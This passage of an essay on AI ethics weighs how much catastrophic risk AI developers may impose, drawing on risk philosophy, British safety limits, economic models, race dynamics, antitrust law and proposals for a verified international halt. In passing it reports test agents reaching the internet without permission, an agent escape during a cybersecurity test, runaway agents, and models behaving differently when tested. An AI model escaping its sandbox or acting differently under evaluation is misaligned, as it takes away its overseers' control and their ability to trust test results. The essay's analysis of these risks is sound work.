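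Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that part of the puzzle comes from treating risk only as probability. A harm can also be more or less abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. If a careful driver kills someone, we look for a special cause such as a failed brake, but if a man playing Russian roulette with a stranger kills her, we need no further explanation. This distinction is useful for AI because it doesn't require an exact probability. By late June 2026, OpenAI's staff had already seen test agents using the internet without permission, so another escape would hardly have been abnormal, whatever its probability.

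### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists judge an act by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. They compare individuals' complaints one by one, so a million small gains do not together outweigh one person's death. They disagree about whether complaints against a risky act should be based on each person's prospects beforehand or on what happens to them.

Frick (2015) defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand in *Contractualism and social risk*. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with lasting damage to a leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If doctors use the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and afterwards each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with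 a limp. But beforehand, the second vaccine gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks doctors can justify it to all of them.

A developer would find this harder to do, because its gamble is good for some people and bad for others. A 1% risk may be worth taking for someone with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure. It makes much less sense for a healthy ten-year-old, who could wait twenty years for the same cure. Frick's approach requires the developer to answer the child's complaint separately, without pointing to how many other people would gain, though it does not give her a veto.

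Critics, including Endörfer in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, object that this approach cannot explain why victims deserve compensation. If doctors justified the vaccine to a child beforehand, it is unclear what complaint her family has if it kills her. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes to count both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. That seems right for AI disasters that leave survivors. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, the developer should have to compensate the victims even if it can show that the release was a reasonable risk beforehand.

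Requiring people's actual consent does not solve the problem, because anyone could then veto almost anything, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates." Philosophers have instead asked what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected well-being. If Rawls is right, they would presumably refuse almost any chance of extinction, whereas if Harsanyi is right, they would accept one for a large enough benefit. Hypothetical consent therefore does little to determine how much risk is acceptable until we know how cautious these people would be.

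### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson builds his own rule by starting with a simple one and correcting it:

1. A risk is acceptable if someone gains more than the risk costs. This lets a factory poison its neighbours for other people's profit.
2. The person at risk must gain more than the risk costs her. This forbids other people's driving, which does her no good.
3. She may instead gain from a system in which everyone runs the same risk. Driving now passes, because she may drive too.
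4. The risks people exchange need not be the same. She may live near one factory and buy the products of another.
5. The exchange must also be fair. Otherwise, a protected upper class could give dangerous jobs to workers who were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson's final rule therefore lets others put a person at risk only within a fair system of shared risks that leaves her better off. Of the answers considered here, this one best explains why we allow driving, since most people use the roads or depend on those who do, and drivers expose one another to much the same danger. By contrast, OpenAI can endanger the farmer without facing any comparable danger from her. A common comparison between AI and cars overlooks this difference. For example, a September 2026 article in the Financial Express pointed out that governments did not ban powerful cars but introduced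 licences, speed limits and safety standards, and it suggested doing something similar for AI.

The exchange would be fair only if she received a reasonable share of the benefits, perhaps through cheap medicines or better harvests. AI companies often predict such gains, but nobody guarantees them to her. Frontier AI therefore currently fails Hansson's test if it poses a substantial risk of catastrophe. Aviation and many other industries also share their benefits unequally, as a developer could point out, but a plane crash doesn't threaten everyone on Earth.

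Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it also needs a limit on the total risk. Even if people shared a gamble equally and all expected to gain from it, they could still have good reason to refuse it if losing meant extinction.

### British safety limits and a 1% risk

Regulators already put numbers on acceptable risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides which risks of death to tolerate. The last column of the table below shows how many people would die each year, on average, if everyone in the world faced the risk in that row.

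| HSE guideline | Yearly chance of death | Average deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever its benefits. Companies below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and most do far better than the limit. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

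A 1% chance of extinction is a hundred times the yearly limit for the public if it all falls in a single year, ten times the limit if it is spread over ten years, and exactly at the limit if it is spread over a century, although the total risk is the same. A yearly limit makes sense for a chemical plant, which runs year after year, but a training run happens once and may do its damage much later, so there is no obvious number of years to divide by.

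A limit on the risk from each activity also lets the total risk grow with the number of activities. By mid-November 2026, developers had released 44 major models that year. If each had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 1 in 230.

The most important difference is that limits on individual risk do not distinguish between scattered deaths and everyone dying together. HSE notes that a person's annual chance of dying is about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime. For someone considering only her own survival, a 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as dangerous as an ordinary year. But extinction would also end her family and country, which would normally outlast her.

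HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would be tolerable only once in 800 billion years. No developer could show that it met that standard, and the absurd result mainly shows that the formula doesn't work at this scale.

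Judging by HSE's figures, a 1% chance of extinction is far more risk than a regulator would normally let a company impose on its neighbours, though we cannot derive an exact limit for AI from them. A sensible limit would cover the combined risk from all developers over a fixed period and be much stricter for extinction than for an accident with survivors.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

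The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his main comparison, a planner can use AI or never use it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, there is a single chance, δ, that everyone dies at once. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year, or becomes infinite immediately. The planner adds up everyone's well-being, gives less weight to later years, counts death as zero and uses AI if

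(1 − δ) × well-being with AI > well-being without AI.

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

It is easy to see why this matters when γ is 2. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If we set today's consumption, c, at 1, this gives

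well-being in a year = 7 − 1/c.

Well-being today is therefore 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, people should accept at most a 1-in-7 (14%) chance of extinction, because a 6-in-7 chance of reaching 7 is worth the same as a guaranteed 6. But on Jones's assumptions, ordinary growth would provide half of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway, so the limit falls to about 7%.

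Jones also considers the possibility that AI halves death rates. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that his planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, but the value of extra years of life does not, so better medicine justifies much more risk than faster growth does. Jones finds the results unappealing when γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, is 1 or below, because the planner would then accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. Economists more often assume that γ is above 1.

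In a simpler version of the model, the danger continues for as long as people use AI. If γ is 1 and the danger is 1% a year, the planner uses AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% a year, the planner never starts. Jones says that he made up both figures and that both are surely within our range of uncertainty.

These results should not be treated as permission to impose the risk. Jones's planner maximises expected benefit, so all the objections to that approach apply here too. Nobody asks the people at risk whether they accept it, and the model assumes that they share the gains equally. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain and might accept a bigger gamble than rich people would, but this supports taking the gamble on their behalf only if they receive the gains.

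Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would reject this, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

The planner cannot choose to wait, either. Jones says it may be best to delay using AI while researchers can still make it safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases where the original had not.

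### Estimates of the risk

Some people building AI think the risk is far above 1%. Miotti and Wasil (2023) report in *Taking control* that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe" at 10–25%. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly." He gave no time frame for either estimate. Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, wrote in Arab News in 2026 that an Anthropic engineer who had resigned saw a more than 10% chance that AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. She didn't name the engineer, who may be Jacob Coxon. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to the Financial Express he warned of catastrophic or even existential harm within the decade but didn't give a number.

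Estimates from outside the companies vary more. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern AI and left Google in 2023, said in late 2024 that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1-in-10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below that of an asteroid wiping us out. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary questions, gave 0.38%.

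These numbers are weak evidence of the risk. They cover different events over different periods, and most of the people who gave them didn't say what precautions they assumed. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so we can't check who is good at it. Many of them have also read one another's estimates, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a safety-minded company, or to quit one publicly, while those who think the danger is tiny have less reason to discuss it.

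Even the more specific warnings can be hard to test. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, said in 2023 that without proper precautions, people could lose control of rogue AI in "as little as a few years". The attack on Hugging Face made his concern more credible, but it wasn't the lasting loss of control he had in mind.

The estimates are better evidence of what a developer's leaders believe, and those beliefs affect what the leaders are justified in doing. If Amodei still thinks the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, he can't call it negligible. His estimated range is above the risk Jones's planner would accept for faster growth when γ is 2 or 3, but below the risk the planner would accept if AI also halved death rates. The comparison is rough because a civilization-scale catastrophe might leave many survivors and Amodei was not estimating Anthropic's own share of the risk.

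Because these estimates are so uncertain, it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil argue that, as in other dangerous industries, companies should have to show that the risk is acceptably low, rather than regulators having to show that it is high. That seems fair, since the companies create the risk.

### The lives that delay could cost

Some people think holding AI back is the more dangerous choice. A person who dies of cancer a year before a cure arrives has lost as much as someone killed by a dangerous model. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

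Jones supposes that 1% of people die each year and that AI could cut this to 0.5%, which would mean 40 million fewer deaths a year among eight billion people. Delaying AI by a year would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as raising the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile if safety researchers used the year to cut that chance from 10% to 9%, saving 80 million lives on average, but not if they cut it only from 1% to 0.9%, saving 8 million.

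This probably exaggerates the harm of delay. Doctors must still test new drugs and hospitals must still deliver them, so holding back a frontier model for a year may delay a cure by much less than a year. Scientists can keep using existing models in the meantime, although the biggest discoveries may need the strongest models.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who would be born later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity could lose a vast number of future lives by developing technology slowly, but that reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Jones finds that concern for later generations can instead favor taking the risk. If AI makes every later generation live longer, his planner may accept a 90% chance of extinction. But Bostrom's comparison is more relevant to a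 short delay, because Jones's planner would otherwise give up AI forever, while a developer that pauses for a year gives up only a year of its benefits.

Dying patients have a strong claim to help, but that does not entitle anyone to endanger the rest of the world for their sake. A patient may take an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing her, but she may not give it to her neighbours without asking them. Most of us accept the same limit on doctors, who may not kill one healthy person to save five others with his organs. Someone who cares only about total deaths would reject this limit, because they count the patient and the neighbours equally and think that refusing the gamble also kills people.

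A delay needs a purpose, though. If a developer waits a year and learns nothing that makes its model safer, the delay will have harmed patients without benefiting anyone.

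## Whether competition excuses a developer that does not hold back

A developer could accept that the risk is high and that it owes strangers special care, but still refuse to stop because someone else would build the same system anyway. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) because he believed it would happen without him. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

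The defence is stronger if whoever would take the company's place is less careful. Stopping would then give the lead to a more dangerous rival, so the company's duty to protect people would become a reason to continue. But a company that calls itself careful has to show that its taking part makes things better, whereas Musk has to show only that his makes no difference.

### The race to the top

Amodei makes the second claim for Anthropic in his November 2026 essay. He calls the strategy a "race to the top," in which Anthropic is meant to show that careful practices are possible and use market pressure to spread them. He denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on the risks can help the public supervise the industry better.

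His best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely.

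The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that a company racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he believes Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so it gives Anthropic a stronger reason to stay near the front than to be first.

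Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant company and country. If Amodei would, competition is his real reason for continuing. If he would not, his case depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety, and he should defend it on those grounds.

Some evidence suggests that good practices spread. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But a company gives up much less by letting in a few evaluators than by postponing its best model, and a rival may let in evaluators too but use the postponement to get ahead.

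### When a careful company lowers the risk

Suppose a reckless developer would create a 10% chance of catastrophe if it had no competitors. A careful company, which would create only a 5% chance, is deciding whether to compete. If it does, the two are equally likely to lead. Competition also makes both hurry, which raises the risk whichever one leads.

| | Risk if the careful company leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
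|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company stays out | – | 10% | 10% |
| It enters and nobody hurries | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| It enters and hurry adds 2 points | 7% | 12% | 9.5% |
| It enters and hurry adds 3 points | 8% | 13% | 10.5% |
| Hurry adds 3 points, but the rival copies safeguards worth 2 | 8% | 11% | 9.5% |

The careful company's entry helps as long as the hurry it causes adds less than 2.5 points. If that company had only a one-in-five chance of leading, the limit would be one point. In the last row, entry changes from harmful to useful because the rival behaves better, which is what the race to the top could achieve.

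A company that actually lowers the overall risk can justify its entry to the people it endangers. Even the healthy ten-year-old who would rather wait for AI's benefits is safer because of it, so the company doesn't have to appeal to anyone else's gains.

A difference of a percentage point or two changes the answer, and informed people's estimates of the risk range from under 1% to 25%. The company choosing the numbers also wants to enter the race. Its staff may sincerely believe they are twice as careful as their rivals, but the rivals' staff may believe the same about themselves.

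The calculation can also come out differently for the next company. Suppose that hurry added 2 points when the first careful company entered, which brought the risk down to 9.5%. A second company, just as careful, then enters and adds another 2 points. If all three are equally likely to lead, the overall risk rises to about 10.7%, which is higher than if the reckless developer had no competitors. Something like this has happened. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI.

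Even a sound case for entering the competition doesn't justify everything the company does afterwards. The company may be right to compete and still be wrong to train a particular model this month, because that decision has its own effect on the total risk.

### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who agrees that his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them, because another scientist would take it if he refused. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, a hired killer can use it too, since somebody will always accept the work. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find the excuse hard to refute.

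Part of Glover's answer concerns harms that many people cause together. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who enter a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. In the same way, a developer that speeds up the race slightly is responsible for a small share of the extra danger, even if nobody could detect the difference it made.

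The scientist's case is harder because his refusal would not change the total, so Glover looks at its side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make the work slightly less respectable and encourage others to refuse. Glover accepts that these effects sometimes don't occur. An obscure scientist with a large family to feed may change nobody's mind, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might change many.

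OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like Russell. If either abandoned a training run and published its reasons, governments and every other developer would notice. So the companies with the most influence on the race have the weakest grounds for claiming that they make no difference to it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two developers that release equally dangerous models therefore can't use each other as an excuse. But Parfit's example doesn't settle the case of a company that claims to reduce the danger by taking part, because neither shooter is trying to prevent the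 death.

Bernard Williams came closer to that case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this advice is wrong, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George would have to set aside convictions he has built his life around.

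Williams is less sure about Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but not obviously so. He adds that if Jim refused and the captain then claimed to have no alternative, the captain would be lying. An executive who says that a rival's launch forced the company to release an unsafe model is lying in the same way.

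Williams's argument is a good defence for a researcher who refuses to work at an AI company, even if someone less scrupulous takes the job. It is a weaker argument that a careful company must stay out. Glover objects that people who protect their own integrity often do so at other people's expense, and the captives in Jim's case don't care about his integrity and are begging him to accept the offer. The people whom AI puts at risk have made no such request of any developer, so a company that compares itself to Jim needs unusually good evidence that it is saving them.

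### Two kinds of competition

Whether rivals can stop racing depends partly on what each most wants. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two situations, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The rival has the same preferences.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** hold back | 3 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** race | 4 | 2 |
| **Coordination problem:** hold back | 4 | 1 |
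| **Coordination problem:** race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each developer would do best by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining whoever races.

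In the coordination problem, a developer would rather hold back along with its rival than race alone, and it races only because it fears being left behind. If we treat the payoffs as amounts rather than just rankings, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Reliable information about the rival could be enough to stop the race.

Whether a developer faces a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends mainly on how bad it thinks winning would be. A company that expects mostly profit from racing while others hold back is in a prisoner's dilemma. Executives who believe that the winner may lose control of its own AI and die with everyone else should see a coordination problem. Several of them talk as if they do. Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal to slow down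 together. But expressing support doesn't commit them to slowing down, and their investors may have different preferences.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, points out in a podcast episode that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This protects OpenAI from being the only company to hold back. But if every company has such a rule, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, much like the downward spirals Glover describes.

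The same episode explains why a developer that pauses would fall further behind once AI research is automated. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might make several months' progress in that time. Nobody knows whether research would speed up that much, but the possibility is a reason to agree on limits before it happens.

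### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculate how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

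A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, these effects balance at

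safety = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the highest skill a team can have. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The following table applies their formulas to the case where μ is 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
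|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in all of these cases. More teams usually do too, but they can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take the fewest risks, while a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

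When everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, again up to 1. A team that is far ahead therefore has room to be careful. This gives some support to people who want careful developers to have a comfortable lead, provided those developers use it for safety.

The model shows how sensible people could end up with a risk that none of them wanted, but it doesn't estimate the real danger. Its teams race only once, and they can't drop out or sign an agreement. Its warning about information applies only to knowledge of how skilled the teams are. Knowing that a rival is keeping to a safety limit is different, because in a coordination problem that knowledge makes restraint possible. Ideally, rivals would prove to one another that they were taking precautions without revealing how close they were to a breakthrough. That may be difficult, since rivals can infer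 a lot about both from the size of a company's training runs.

### Agreements between companies

If the American developers are in a coordination problem, US antitrust law may stop them from solving it by agreeing to slow down. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new products looks very much like one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

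Competitors that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still lose in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and left that question to Congress.

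The companies still have lawful options. They can lobby together for a law that binds all of them, and each can slow down on its own. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A company can therefore fairly cite antitrust law as a reason not to sign a private pact, but the law is a poor excuse if the company has never asked permission for a joint limit.

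The government would have good reason to be cautious about giving permission, because companies that agree to slow down could also keep prices high and newcomers out. Similarly, The Financial Express argues that common regulations would stop safety from being a competitive disadvantage, but that expensive ones could strengthen the biggest companies. An exemption should therefore cover only specific safety limits, and someone other than the companies should supervise them.

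*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

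The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement doesn't call for a pause. The signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that the new controls won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the controls before the government gets involved.

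Schulman also says he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This is probably the statement's most useful effect, because in a coordination problem each side needs to know that the other also wants to hold back. After July, signatories could not easily claim that their rivals had shown no interest in doing so. But the signatories promised nothing about their own conduct, and some of them could have ordered a delay that week.

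### Checking what a rival is doing

An agreement would do little good if each side suspected the other of cheating. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Frontier AI also leaves physical traces, because a developer needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and huge data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

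Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They suggest tracing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them. Evaluators embedded in companies could do some of the same work.

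Limits on computing are easier to check than limits on dangerous abilities, which depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when tested. But computing limits weaken over time as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100 units of computing today would need only one in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

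### The argument from China

An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on advanced chip exports. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't easily lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

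Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, is in San Francisco, not China. If both companies delayed by a month, neither would fall behind the other, and both would still be ahead of the Chinese developers. Fear of falling behind China can justify limiting how long they wait, but it doesn't explain why they can't wait at all.

Chinese developers can make the same argument about American ones, and with more reason, because they are behind. American progress may also speed up Chinese progress. According to the Financial Express, Anthropic says Chinese companies have tried to extract its models' capabilities. To the extent that such attempts succeed, American companies add to the threat they say they are racing against when they improve their own models.

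Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States denies it the best chips.

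When Trump met Xi Jinping later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what the Americans called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel. The channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit training or let either side inspect the other's chips, so it does nothing yet to remove the excuse of competition.

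### MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt

An agreement that did remove the excuse would have to go much further. Scher and colleagues propose one, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers could show how to build it safely, possibly for decades. Its main rules depend on how many calculations a company uses to train a model:

- **More than 10²⁴:** Nobody may train the model. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, used about four times as many.
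- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** The company needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Fewer than 10²²:** The company needs no permission.

Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models. Governments would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because such research would undermine the limits on computing. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first, and then other measures to disrupt their AI projects.

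The proposal has obvious drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues admit. The United States would give up its lead, everybody would lose the benefits of better AI, inspectors could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to produce tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is a long way off, the public would get little in return for giving governments these powers.

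A secret project is also a serious problem. The better everyone else kept to the agreement, the more a country could gain by breaking it. The research ban would be especially hard to enforce because people can develop new methods with few chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track the relevant researchers, since there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of them. They accept that the agreement might fail, and that there isn't yet the political will to adopt it.

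They therefore suggest starting with openness and confidence-building and adding stricter rules later. Governments could take those early steps without accepting MIRI's view that only a halt is enough. For example, the United States and China could each declare their largest training runs and let the other check a few of them. This wouldn't stop either country from developing AI, but it would test whether verification works before their safety depended on it.

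### What a developer owes in the meantime

Competition can excuse a developer from some delays that would otherwise be its duty, though there is no agreement on this. The developer doesn't have to wait if waiting would give the lead to a more reckless company and so raise the total risk. But it has to show that this is true of the particular model and delay.

Many precautions hardly affect a developer's position in the race. OpenAI could have stopped its cybersecurity test when the alarm went off in June 2026 without losing the lead. Securing test systems properly and warning outsiders about an escape wouldn't put a developer behind either. A company can't use competition as an excuse for skipping precautions that would have delayed it by a few days.

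A company that is ahead should also be willing to use up its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and finds a dangerous flaw that will take three months to fix. It may believe that the most careful company should lead, but it would still be leading after the fix, so if it releases the model without waiting, it is protecting its profits.

The decision is harder for a company that is level with its rival. It should first tell the rival about the flaw, since the rival's model may well have it too, and fixing both models would reduce the danger more than winning would. If the rival ignores the warning, the company should publish its estimate of the risk with and without its release, and let outsiders check the reasoning. If the estimate is too uncertain to show that releasing the model would make people safer, the company should hold it back, because it is the one asking strangers to bear the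 risk.

A developer should also say publicly what limits it would accept if its competitors accepted them too. Anthropic, for instance, could name a limit on its next training run, say which companies would have to accept the same limit, and describe the evidence it would need from them. Lawyers would have to check the wording, and the government might have to approve it. Anthropic would lose very little if everyone refused, and the other companies would find it harder to claim that they were only waiting to be asked.

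## When trusting a developer's restraint is reasonable

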